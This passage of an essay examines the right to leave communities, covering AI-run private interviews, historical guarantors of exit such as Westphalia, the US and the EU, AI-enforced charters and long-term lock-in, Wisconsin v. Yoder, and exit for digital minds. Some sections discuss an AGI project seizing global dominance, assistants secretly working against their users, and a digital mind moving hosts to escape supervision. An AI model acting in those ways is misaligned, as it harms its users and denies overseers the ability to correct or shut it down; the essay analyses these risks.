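A protector could interview people in private to find out whether they are staying in a community freely. AI could make this practical for a whole population, since a single system could talk to thousands of people a day in their own languages.

The interviews would have to include every adult, because if only people who asked for an interview got one, asking would reveal a wish to leave. The inspectors would have to bring their own devices, use rooms that nobody had bugged and keep every interview about the same length. Anyone who said she wanted to go would need to be able to leave that day, along with any relatives the community might punish. Otherwise, an honest answer could put her in danger without helping her.

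Randomised response, a survey technique, could protect people who fear that their answers will leak. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Anyone who gets heads says "yes, I want to leave", whether or not it's true, and anyone who gets tails answers honestly. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person wants to leave. If 600 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 said it because of the coin. The other 100 come from the roughly 500 people who answered honestly, so about 20 percent of the community wants to leave.

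The method also exposes crude cheating. If a ruler orders everyone to say no and they obey, the inspectors will see far fewer than 500 yeses and know something is wrong. But a cleverer ruler would order people to say yes on heads and no on tails, which would look like a community where nobody wants to leave. The method is also unreliable for small groups. In a sect of 50, the estimate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. And because the method shows only how many people want to leave, the inspectors would still need another way to find and help them.

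Even a private interview can mislead. Human Rights Watch spoke to a Uyghur whose mother had permission to visit a third country for 15 days. The two had not met for eight years. The mother went home on time because otherwise the authorities might have confiscated the family's property and punished other relatives. If an interviewer had asked her at the airport whether she was returning by choice, she might well have said yes. The interviewer would also need to ask what would happen if she stayed abroad, and someone would have to be able to check on her relatives afterwards.

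The visits China arranges for Uyghurs living abroad show how a government might prepare for inspectors. Officials gave some visitors scripts praising the Communist Party, and handlers watched them closely. Inspectors who accepted local guides and interpreters could expect similar treatment. An AI interviewer would reduce the need for local interpreters, but a ruler who broke into the system would get a list of everyone who had said they wanted to leave.

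### Whose assistant is it?

Whether AI helps or hinders someone who wants to leave depends above all on who controls the systems she relies on. If a woman asks how to emigrate, an AI assistant that works for her finds a country that needs her skills, translates her certificates and warns her to check for an exit ban before she books a ticket. An assistant that works for the ruler might tell her that foreigners are hostile, lose her application and report her to the police. Unlike East Germans, who could see the Berlin Wall, she might never learn that her assistant had stopped her.

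Leaving becomes easier to block as people depend on fewer systems for more of their lives. If one provider handles a person's messages, money, work and travel, a ruler who controls that provider can block every step from learning about other places to moving there. If she can choose among several independent providers, the ruler has to control them all or ban the ones that won't cooperate.

Refusals by AI companies offer limited protection. OpenAI could ban the officials because they used its service. In another case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*, its models helped debug code for a tool meant to report on protests in the West to Chinese security services, but the tool itself seemed to run on another company's model. The developers had also used a version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. A government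 that runs its own copy of a model can train it not to refuse. Downloadable models also give ordinary people the best chance of getting advice that nobody else can read, so restricting them would hurt leavers as well as rulers.

Independent AI is of little use, though, to someone who is physically prevented from leaving. For now, governments keep people in mainly with guards, confiscated passports and threats to relatives, while AI mainly helps officials choose their targets and harass people who have already left. A sovereign government that controls its own territory, networks and AI can probably gain more from the technology than its subjects can, since it can seize their devices while keeping control of its cameras.

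The balance looks better for someone in a closed community inside a freer country. In the earlier example, the elders of Hannah's community control her job and her reputation, but not the police, the phone network or the roads. She has never rented a room or opened a bank account, but a private assistant could teach her to do both in an evening and put her in touch with a shelter. Her husband could still search her phone, so she might need to use the assistant at a public library.

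## Who could enforce a right to leave, and what would restrain the enforcer

Hannah's assistant is useful partly because the police in her country are stronger than her elders, so she can call the police if her husband locks the door. A Chinese engineer whose own government has banned her from leaving has nobody comparable to call.

An exit right needs a guarantor, a body or mechanism that enforces it against communities that violate it. The guarantor must be able to override even the strongest community, or that community could stop anyone from leaving. But people can't escape from a guarantor that strong. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls such a guarantor the "non-exitable enforcement layer". According to the essay, this problem probably isn't fatal, since liberal countries already rely on a state in this way, but it will likely matter more after AGI, when a guarantor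 might have to restrain groups with vastly different capabilities.

It is much easier for a guarantor of exit rights to be both effective and answerable when power is widely spread. Suppose ten communities each have a military strength of 10. A guarantor with a strength of 35 could defeat any three of them, but all ten together could overthrow it. If one community grows to 200, the guarantor needs a strength of more than 200 to open that community's borders. The other nine have only 90 between them, so they could resist an abusive guarantor only with help from the large community, which is the one the guarantor most needs to restrain.

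### Augsburg and Westphalia

The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of territories in central Europe, adopted an exit right in the 1555 Peace of Augsburg. The settlement let princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Article 24 let subjects who disagreed sell their property, pay a reasonable departure tax and move elsewhere with their families.

The right to emigrate under the Peace of Augsburg (1555) had large gaps. Lords kept their claims over serfs, so many peasants still needed permission to go. Calvinists and Anabaptists gained nothing, because the peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans. An imperial court could rule against a prince, but the Empire had hardly any troops of its own and relied on neighbouring princes to carry out the judgment. By about 1600, religious quarrels had paralysed the system for reviewing the court's decisions, and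 the Thirty Years' War began in 1618.

The Peace of Westphalia ended that war in 1648. One of its treaties, the Treaty of Osnabrück, set fairly detailed rules for how princes had to treat religious dissenters, although Ramsahoye follows the usual reading of Westphalia as the origin of the principle that states may not interfere in each other's internal affairs. The treaty added Calvinists to the protected faiths and generally preserved the forms of worship that had existed in 1624. Subjects who changed their religion after the peace might have to leave, but they had at least three years to do so. Their ruler could not refuse them the birth and trade certificates they would need elsewhere.

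The same clause let rulers expel people. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants to leave. He called them rebels and gave those without property eight days instead of three years. Protestant princes protested and won property owners a few extra months. Most of the exiles found a home because the king of Prussia wanted settlers for land that plague had emptied.

Every party to the Peace of Westphalia had a duty to defend it, and to take up arms for an injured party if three years of negotiation and legal action failed. Yet none of them went to war for the Salzburg Protestants. France and Sweden, as guarantors of the peace, also had a standing excuse to interfere in German politics.

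### The United States

The American federal government became a far stronger guarantor of the right to leave than the Holy Roman Emperor. In *Crandall v. Nevada* (1868), the Supreme Court reduced the cost of exit by striking down a one-dollar tax on everyone who left Nevada by train or stagecoach. California later made it a crime to bring poor people into the state. In *Edwards v. California* (1941), the Court opened that destination to them by overturning the conviction of a man who had driven his unemployed brother-in-law there from Texas.

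The Constitution of 1787 required states to hand over people who had escaped from slavery in other states. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave much of this work to federal officials. An accused person could not testify or have a jury. The commissioner who heard the case received $10 for sending the person into slavery and $5 for setting them free. Anyone who helped an escape could face six months in prison and a $1,000 fine.

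A common authority was supposed to break any pact between neighbouring rulers to return each other's runaways. In the United States, the federal government instead enforced the return of fugitive slaves, and a weaker one would have returned fewer people. In 1859 the US Supreme Court overruled Wisconsin's highest court, which had freed Sherman Booth, an editor who had helped to rescue a fugitive.

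People who reached a free state were therefore still in danger, and thousands went on to Canada, where federal law did not apply. Under a world government with a similar law, they could not have escaped that law by going to another country.

The mistake was also very hard to correct. A constitutional amendment needed the support of three-quarters of the states, and in 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33, enough to block one. (Fifteen states could still block an amendment today.) In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot. The Thirteenth Amendment finally abolished slavery in 1865, after the war had killed more than 600,000 people.

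### Free movement in the European Union

The European Union protects movement between 27 countries without an army of its own. National courts must apply EU law even when it conflicts with their own country's law. The European Commission can also take a government to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

In the *Jipa* case (2008), Romanian officials wanted to stop a citizen from travelling to Belgium because Belgium had sent him back for living there illegally. The Court of Justice held that free movement includes the right to leave one's own country. Romania could restrict that right only if the man's own conduct posed a genuine and serious threat. The fact that Belgium had sent him back was not enough.

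The European Union's main leverage is that governments want its money and access to its market. In 2024 its Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking asylum rules. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. Such deductions would have little effect on a ruler who wanted nothing from the Union.

The right is also weaker for poor people. EU citizens who want to stay in another member state for more than three months generally need a job, or health insurance and enough money to support themselves. Someone who is too ill to work and has no savings may find that no other country has to let her stay.

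Unlike the American states, EU members may leave. When Britain left, its citizens, including the 16 million who had voted to remain, lost the automatic right to live in any member state except Ireland. Those who had already moved could mostly stay. Letting communities leave a guarantor helps to restrain it, but it also lets a government end its own citizens' exit right. A ruler who wanted to trap people could withdraw and then close the border.

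### Próspera

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, with its own rules, courts and taxes. It resembles one community in an archipelago, but it depends on a charter that the state could withdraw.

Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to such zones, describes how the charter came about. Congress changed the Constitution in 2011 to allow an earlier version, but the Supreme Court struck it down in October 2012. Two months later Congress removed the four judges who had led the opposition to it, and in January 2013 passed a similar scheme. Próspera opened almost seven years later, with money from Silicon Valley investors. In 2021 a committee of people close to the president oversaw the zones, and the Supreme Court gave the zones a special jurisdiction modelled on English-style common law.

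A new government opposed the zones. Congress repealed the law authorising them in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. The company that runs Próspera has claimed almost $11 billion from Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024. By September 2026 it had rejoined, but the zones "remain legally void", according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026).

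An ICSID tribunal can order a state to pay an investor, but it can't restore a zone's courts, and a resident who preferred Próspera's rules has no claim of her own. An archipelago of such zones would therefore need a guarantor that host states couldn't overrule. Yet Congress's treatment of the judges gave Hondurans good reason to want the power of repeal, since a charter that nobody could repeal would have made that abuse permanent.

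### Four guarantors for a world with advanced AI

People have suggested several ways to keep order among powerful communities after AGI. The table judges four of them as guarantors of exit.

| Guarantor | Power over violators | Protection against abuse | Ability to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world authority | Very high | Weak, unless its members can restrain one another | Fair if its mandate expires, otherwise poor |
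| Treaty among rival powers | High against small communities, low against the powers themselves | Fair, unless the rivals collude | Fair, since they can renegotiate |
| AI bound to a fixed charter | Very high if it controls police and weapons | Good against bribery, poor against whoever writes the charter | Very poor |
| Defence dominance with no enforcer | None | Good against outsiders, none against a person's own rulers | Good only where rulers allow it |

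MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, suggest that the first project to build AGI could become a world authority without anyone planning it. Its governing board would control its AI systems, and if those systems quickly became far more capable, the project might be able to disarm every other military and stop rivals from catching up. MacAskill and Hadshar think the chance of this is high enough to affect how governments set up such a project.

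They would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single country, partly because a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship. In their simple model, each country has a 20 percent chance of having a leader who wants autocratic power. If four countries must all agree, the chance that all four leaders want it is 0.16 percent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* likewise says that much of the benefit would come from stopping the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

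The model assumes that the four countries fail independently. A commenter on the note objects that people often agree more with some foreigners than with their compatriots, so one political movement could win power in several countries at once. The result also depends on unanimity. If three of the four countries could impose their will on the fourth, the chance would rise to 2.7 percent.

But unanimity makes it harder to rescue anyone. Suppose each of the four countries independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting a justified rescue. If all four must agree, they will act only 41 percent of the time. If any one of them can authorise it, a rescue will go ahead over 99 percent of the time. An authority meant to protect exit could therefore require unanimous consent to restrict the right but allow any single member to enforce it. A member might still use a rescue as a pretext for conquest,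 so letting one country send a plane or open an embassy would be safer than letting it send troops.

A treaty among rivals would put no single power in charge. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that two countries could design all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty between them. Each country would need to verify how the other's AIs worked, which might become possible if researchers learn to understand such systems well enough. Designing the AIs this way would remove a weakness of the Peace of Westphalia, whose parties could decline to fight when someone broke the rules.

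Without such machinery, people's ability to leave depends on relations between the rivals. In 1974 the United States made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, but as relations worsened the number fell to about 1,000 a year by the mid-1980s. The rivals could also agree to return each other's refugees, and machines that enforced that treaty perfectly would send every refugee back to the state they had fled.

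An AI bound to a charter could be more even-handed, since it would not take bribes or have a family to fear for. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use one to preserve a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal, then design every military and police system to obey the AI. It would store copies of the original AI in many places and use them to check that later versions still had the same goals. But nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably keep to a goal like this, and the AI would also enforce any mistakes in the charter.

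Defence dominance, a condition in which protecting a community takes far fewer resources than attacking it, could keep the peace without an enforcer. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that cooperation might then be in everyone's interest, but that nothing comparable enforces a right to leave. A ruler may gain a lot by holding people who cannot strike back.

Strong defences also protect a ruler who won't let people leave. Suppose a sect has defences worth 5, and outsiders are willing to spend 200 on freeing its members. If attacking costs three times as much as defending, a rescue costs 15, which the outsiders will spend. If attacking costs a hundred times as much, a rescue costs 500, and they won't attempt it. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case whoever first controlled them could keep them indefinitely. *How to Make the Future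 Better* warns that one country could also come to dominate the others without fighting, by seizing enough of the solar system's resources.

Ramsahoye wants strong defences against cultures that try to take over their neighbours, but warns that closing borders and filtering information would also trap a community's own members. He therefore favours a democratic world federation that protects both exit and entry, and supports non-violent intervention against regimes that block them. A regime that was safe from attack and needed no trade could probably ignore such pressure.

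A coalition with a limited mandate seems the least bad of these options, because its members could restrain one another and still overpower most violators. AI could help by checking borders and interpreting the rules, without having the final say. A military advantage for defenders might keep communities at peace, but it can't guarantee that people can leave them.

### How AI could preserve an institution almost indefinitely

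Whichever guarantor people choose, they might be unable to replace it later. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with what has ended regimes in the past. Foreign armies invade, leaders die, and supporters rebel. New technologies also spread new values, as when printing helped Protestantism. Even a foreign country's success can weaken a regime. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and its AI officials would not age or need to be replaced.

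The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have said about new situations. An AI could instead store a detailed understanding of the drafters' wishes, or perhaps copies of their minds. Computers can keep this information intact by storing several copies and using the version that most copies share. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of an error, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Keeping the copies far apart makes it less likely that a local disaster would destroy them all.

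The institution would also have to keep its officials loyal, which is harder. An AI official that spends centuries learning about the world might gradually change its values. The institution could reset its systems often, test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. For important decisions, it could wake several copies of the original AI, describe the situation to them in different ways and let them debate it. If some idea kept changing its AIs' values, the institution could ban the idea, and in an extreme case it could stop all progress in philosophy.

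Finally, it would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build enough loyal AIs to far outnumber any possible rebels, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a competing power. They add that it might need to stop people from leaving its territory to settle empty parts of space.

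A guarantor of exit rights might open the borders of every community under it and still have a strong reason to close its own, because people who left could return as rivals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a society could remain stable for a very long time, not that one is likely to. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing altogether. They are less sure that AI systems could keep the same values while learning. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

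The same methods could preserve good or bad institutions. If the fixed goal were to let every adult leave her community, a woman born a million years from now could rely on it even if almost everyone around her had turned against the idea. But she could never escape if the goal were to keep everyone loyal to a particular religion.

A well-meant guarantee could also preserve the blind spots of the people who wrote it. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about what the American Constitution means. Madison told Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788 that the clause on fugitives was there to help owners reclaim enslaved people. An AI that faithfully enforced his intentions would still return people who escaped slavery to their owners, and one that enforced the Peace of Augsburg would still exclude Calvinists from the right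 to leave.

### Whether a dominant institution is likely

Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument assumes a dominant institution unlike any that has existed. They think the important question is how one could arise, which is more about politics than technology. Liberal democracies already have ways to prevent one from arising, including elections, the separation of powers and individual rights. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that groups with different values would agree to give one body permanent power when they could bind themselves with more limited laws and contracts.

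This is a good reply to anyone who treats lock-in as an automatic result of AGI. But the past absence of such an institution is weak evidence about a world with AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time. MacAskill and Hadshar also describe how one could arise if a single project gained such a large lead that it could rule without anyone's agreement. How plausible that is depends mainly on whether one project could get so far ahead before others caught up or intervened.

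The reply also leaves out smaller tyrannies. MacAskill argues that a single country could use the same methods at home without ruling the world. If defence were also much easier than attack, its neighbours might never be able to free its people. Preventing a world government would not help these people, whom an exit right is supposed to protect.

Goldstein and Salib also suggest that fixed values might do limited harm, because markets can make people better off even when they are selfish. That is reassuring only if people can choose whom to trade with and where to live. Someone whose government has permanently closed the border gets little from a competitive market on the other side.

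### A rule against permanent rules

A permanent rule against permanent rules would itself be a kind of lock-in. But if a majority could repeal it, that majority could then impose whatever permanent rules it liked.

The paradox is less serious once we distinguish entrenchment from lock-in. An entrenched rule is hard to change, but people know how to change it and could realistically do so. Goldstein and Salib give the example of the US Bill of Rights, which ordinary laws cannot override but a constitutional amendment can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An exit charter could work this way, with AI protecting both the rules and the procedure for changing them.

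Making a charter hard to amend can block good changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose an amendment must pass three votes, held ten years apart. A harmful amendment has a 20 percent chance of passing each vote, and a good one has a 60 percent chance. If the votes are independent, the harmful amendment has a 0.8 percent chance of passing all three, and the good one has about a 22 percent chance. The procedure also takes at least twenty years to correct an urgent mistake.

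It would make sense to make the exit right easier to extend than to restrict. A simple majority might be enough to extend it to people the charter had left out, as Westphalia did for Calvinists, while restricting it would require all three votes. People who feared the restriction would then have twenty years to leave. Officials or judges would sometimes disagree about whether an amendment restricted the right. For example, they might disagree about whether a rule making people repay their community for their education before leaving collected a fair debt or demanded a ransom.

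The charter would also have to protect its own amendment procedure. A rule that 90 percent of voters must agree to abolish the exit right is useless if 51 percent can lower that threshold. Voting shares are also hard to keep fixed for long. MacAskill and Hadshar want each country in their coalition to have a set share of the votes, so that none can take over by rapidly increasing its population, but they recognise that these shares could become very unfair as populations change.

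They also suggest a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years, like the founding agreement of the satellite organisation Intelsat. People could then design a lasting system once they have more experience and better advice from AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason for that care, since the constitution of a global government with no rival states might last for an extremely long time.

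A temporary guarantor could still become permanent. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. An expiry date helps only if someone can make the guarantor obey it. The member countries would therefore need to keep enough soldiers, weapons and computing power to refuse the guarantor's orders when its mandate ended. This would also leave the guarantor weaker against any member that trapped its own people in the meantime.

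## Children, dependants and digital minds who cannot leave

Even a guarantor of exit rights that never weakened could only enforce a decision to leave, and a four-year-old can't make that decision. She doesn't know that other communities exist, couldn't compare them with her own if she did, and would need an adult to take her to one and raise her there. Because she can't leave, the earlier model sets no floor for her, however good life is elsewhere.

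A child's parents can take her out of a community, and most would if it treated her badly. That gives her some protection against the community but none against her parents. Kukathas's argument that staying in a group amounts to accepting its authority doesn't apply to her, since she has never been able to leave on her own.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The best-known legal dispute about this concerns the Amish, Christian communities in North America whose members dress plainly, restrict technology and live apart from wider society. Three fathers in Wisconsin, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, although state law required attendance until 16. A county court fined them $5 each. They argued that high school would teach their children to value competition and worldly success, and would endanger the whole family's salvation.

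In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled six to one for the Amish fathers. Wisconsin had argued that some Amish children would leave their church as adults and would need the extra schooling to manage outside it. Chief Justice Warren Burger called this "highly speculative". In Teaching American History's excerpts from the case, he says that there was no specific evidence of people leaving the Amish, and that those with farm skills and habits of hard work would find a market for them.

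Many people had left the Amish before the ruling. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used a 1993 directory to trace the adult children of a large settlement in Ohio. About 21 percent of those born between 1928 and 1947 were no longer Amish. Most people who leave do so as young adults, so most of this group had probably left before the ruling. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, reports that one member of the majority, Justice Byron White, did point out that many Amish children left. Burger mainly asked whether those who left would become a burden on society. A woman who supports herself by cleaning houses is not a burden, but she may still have lost the chance to become a nurse.

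Justice William Douglas partly dissented, because the Court had weighed only the interests of the parents and the state. He wrote that the ruling put at risk "the future of the student, not the future of the parents", and that a court should seek the views of any child mature enough to have them. Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that she shared her father's objection, so Douglas accepted the result in her case. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested the other children disagreed with their parents, but those children had not testified.

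Asking them would have been better than guessing, but a 14-year-old girl who tells a judge she wants to go to high school then goes home to parents who think high school endangers her soul. Even if the judge hears her in private, her parents will learn what she said when the judge orders them to send her.

Courts long treated *Yoder* as an exception for the Amish. Canopy Forum's *Yoders Rumspringa* (2026) explains that this changed with *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which the Supreme Court relied on *Yoder* to support Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using LGBTQ-themed books. Parents therefore have more power to limit what their children hear about other ways of life. But on 3 December 2026 the Court refused a Maine father's request to exempt his son from vaccines on religious grounds, as Totenberg and Hopz (2026) report in *Supreme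 Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*.

### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that adults can violate some of a child's rights before she is able to use them. A baby can't choose a career or a religion, but someone who makes sure she never learns to read has already taken much of that choice away. Feinberg called these rights-in-trust and summed them up as the child's right to an open future. The right to leave a community at 18 seems a clear example of a right-in-trust. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, treats *Yoder* as the test case.

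Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro criticised the ruling along similar lines in 1996. They see parental authority as a trust that parents hold for the child's benefit. In their view, a man's freedom to live by his religion doesn't give him a claim over another person's life, even his daughter's. They also think she needs enough education to take part in democratic politics and to examine the life she was brought up in, even if she never leaves her community. Raley (2011), in *Yoder Revisited*, argues that courts should overturn the decision, under which tens of thousands of people have grown up without a high school education.

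Burger's opinion contains a reasonable defence of the parents. He wrote that nobody can assume today's majority is right and the Amish are wrong. He also argued that high school would take children away at the age when they have to learn the work and attitudes of an Amish adult, so compulsory attendance might force whole communities to assimilate or move away.

Nobody can keep every option open, which is a further difficulty for Feinberg. An hour spent on chemistry can't be spent learning to farm, and some ways of life are hard to enter unless a person starts young. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that he and his colleagues found only 154 people who had joined the Amish from outside in the past 70 or 80 years. An ordinary American childhood may close off Amish life about as firmly as an Amish childhood closes off medicine. The comparison is a little unfair, because few outsiders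 want to become Amish and the Amish don't turn them away. The state isn't neutral, either. *Social Reproduction and Religious Reproduction* describes the case as a clash between a society and a set of parents who each want to pass on their way of life.

The right to an open future is more convincing as a minimum than as a demand for as many options as possible. A young adult should be able to leave without disaster, which requires reading, arithmetic, the language spoken outside and some way to earn a living. Eight years of school and a trade nearly meet that minimum. A sect like those that worried Okin would fall far short if it stopped teaching girls at age nine.

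### How many Amish young people stay

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200 and estimates that at least 85 percent of children join the church as young adults. Before they decide, many go through Rumspringa, a period when they see something of the outside world. Those who never join lose some contact and support, but those who join and later leave face excommunication and shunning, which often cuts them off from their family completely. A woman who is baptised at 19 because her friends are, and changes her mind at 30, therefore loses much more than if she had never joined.

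Up to 15 percent don't join, so leaving is clearly possible, but this figure doesn't show that everyone else stays freely. Suppose that Amish life is worth 70 to Miriam and life outside would be worth 60. She would stay even if leaving itself did her no harm. Lena's life outside would also be worth 60, and Amish life is worth only 45 to her, but leaving would do her 30 worth of harm. She therefore stays too, and both women count as retained in a census.

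To tell them apart, researchers would have to know what happens when leaving becomes easier. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports Kraybill's finding that the most traditional Amish families lose under 6 percent of their children and the most progressive about half. He says seclusion can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating, which suggests that the traditional groups contain some people like Lena. But leaving also changes less for children from progressive families, because they already live much like members of neighbouring churches that allow cars.

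The Ohio settlement points the other way.

| Born | Turned 14 | No longer Amish in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 1942–1951 | 31% |
| 1938–1947 | 1952–1961 | 17% |
| 1948–1957 | 1962–1971 | 11% |
| 1958–1967 | 1972–1981 | 5% |

Between 1973 and 1993 the share of men there who farmed fell from 31 to 17 percent, as more worked in factories and construction. Young people saw more of the outside world, yet fewer left. Greksa and Korbin suggest that greater contact may help young people judge both ways of life, and that most then prefer their own. They also suggest that the two ways of life have grown further apart, which could make leaving harder. Most of the decline in leaving came before *Yoder* could have affected anyone's schooling, so the ruling can't be the main cause.

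The ruling may have changed who stays. *Religious prohibition and sacrifice* (2020) finds that restricting high school helped the Amish exclude people who took little part in religious life. If so, those who remain may seem content partly because less devout people have left. The evidence counts against the idea that ignorance alone keeps most Amish people from leaving, but it doesn't show how many Lenas there are.

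### Whether compulsory lessons would be enough

Alexander relies on UniGov's compulsory class to tell children that they can leave. In the essay on Slate Star Codex Abridged, he recognises that an abused child may be too young to know she can escape, or may feel that leaving would betray her family.

The Amish evidence suggests that such a class would change few minds by itself, because many Amish teenagers already work alongside outsiders. Knowing somebody who has left may matter more. In the Ohio settlement, at least one younger child left in 60 percent of the families whose first-born had left, compared with 15 percent of other families. This could be because siblings grow up in the same home. But if the first-born's example explains even part of the difference, UniGov would do well to have former members teach the class.

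Many parents would see the class as an attack on their religion. Stolzenberg argues in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out* that courts misunderstand this complaint when they answer that exposing children to other ways of life leaves them free to choose. Some fundamentalist Christians believe that teaching a child to regard her faith as one option among many is itself harmful. They are right that the lesson isn't neutral, but it still seems worth imposing, because children can't use a right they don't know about.

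The lessons about leaving don't protect children who are too young to act on them. A girl whose father beats her from the age of four might not understand that she could leave until she is 12. Alexander also doesn't give a minimum age for the free ticket. If a seven-year-old asks for one because her parents sent her to bed early, an official has to decide whether she means it and who would bring her up instead.

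Such decisions involve judging ways of life, which UniGov was supposed to avoid. In 2025 West Virginia's highest court let a baby boy stay with the Amish family who had adopted his three sisters. The guardian appointed to represent him had objected that he would lose his rights to education, healthcare and exposure to technology. Young children in the archipelago would depend far more on judges like these, and on UniGov's strict child-rearing laws, than on the ticket, yet Alexander mentions those laws only briefly.

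### Disabled adults, carers and animals

Some adults with severe intellectual disabilities will never be able to compare communities, so a guardian has to decide for them. If the guardian is mistreating them, possibly no one will ask for them to be moved. Many others can say where they want to live if someone asks in a way they can answer, so a guarantor should assume that each person can until it has tried asking this way.

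Dependants' carers may be trapped too. A mother who could easily move on her own may stay because no other community will admit her disabled son, or because he would lose the few people who know how to feed and calm him. In the model, his losses are part of her exit cost.

Animals can't choose to leave, and their owners' freedom to move may leave the animals worse off. If one island bans small cages for hens, a farmer can take the hens to an island that allows such cages. A parent could avoid a child labour law in the same way. An exit right helps whoever decides whether to leave, so rules that protect dependants have to apply in every community.

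### What leaving would mean for a digital mind

Nobody knows whether any present AI system has interests that others could harm. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 15 to 20 percent probability that it was conscious, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV reject the idea that AI could be conscious. A model's estimate is poor evidence, because it learned to discuss consciousness from human writing and its developer's training shaped its answers. But if some digital minds have interests, or come to have them, it would be very hard to give them a right to leave.

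A person who leaves takes her body with her, but a digital mind needs a computer to run on. It can leave only if someone transfers its files, another host accepts them, and somebody pays for the hardware. If hosting costs 50 a day and the mind can earn only 40, it will soon lose its hosting. The new host would also control everything the mind perceives and remembers, and could switch it off. Without outside inspection, leaving would only place the mind under another host's absolute power.

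Copying poses a deeper problem for digital minds. Suppose a digital clerk leaves the company that runs it and moves to another host. The company then starts a backup from the week before, when the clerk had not yet thought of leaving. The original clerk is free, but the copy does the same job under the same conditions, and the company has lost nothing. Turgot's argument fails here because it relied on a king losing a subject he couldn't easily replace.

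A digital exit right would have to give the mind some control over its copies. The old host might have to delete any it still held, and an inspector might have to check that it had. But if each copy is a mind with interests of its own, deleting it might amount to killing it.

One good reason to keep AI systems where they are is that developers could no longer correct a dangerous system or switch it off if it moved to computers they didn't control. A request to leave might come from a mind that somebody was mistreating or from one that wanted to escape supervision, and it could be difficult to tell which. A right to a supervised transfer to an approved host would be safer than a right to move freely, though it would also be a weaker right.

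### Minds designed to stay

An owner who can design minds may not need to block the exit, because he could train a mind to want to stay whatever happens to it. Suppose its experiences are so dreadful that its life is bad for it overall, but its strongest desire is to go on serving him. It will refuse every offer to leave, even though nobody has forced it to stay, and it would honestly give the same answer to an inspector who asked in private.

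This could happen without any cruel intention. Nozick hoped that people would leave bad communities until only good ones remained. An owner of digital minds can select the members instead. If he starts a thousand slightly different minds, discards the ones that ask to leave and copies the rest, he will end up with minds that don't ask, even if he never treats them any better. Amish parents can't select their children this way, and some of their children leave.

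Nozick's thought experiment forbids people to imagine minds designed to want to stay. A real guarantor would have to restrict which minds people may create, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line. Every designed mind gets its desires from somewhere, and one designed to enjoy mathematics has no obvious complaint. A more promising test is whether a mind's wish to stay depends on how its owner treats it. If it stays because its life is good, it would want to leave if its life became terrible, which gives its owner a reason to treat it well that would be missing if it would stay through anything.

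Even this test has problems. Mistreating a mind to see whether it objects would be cruel if it can suffer, and its answers to hypothetical questions might be unreliable. Inspectors would also need access to any computer large enough to run such a mind. And developers who worry about losing control of AI want systems that don't try to leave. A mind that can't suffer doesn't need a way out, so the safest way to respect both concerns would be to avoid creating minds that are likely to suffer, at least until people understand them better.

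### A private universe for everyone

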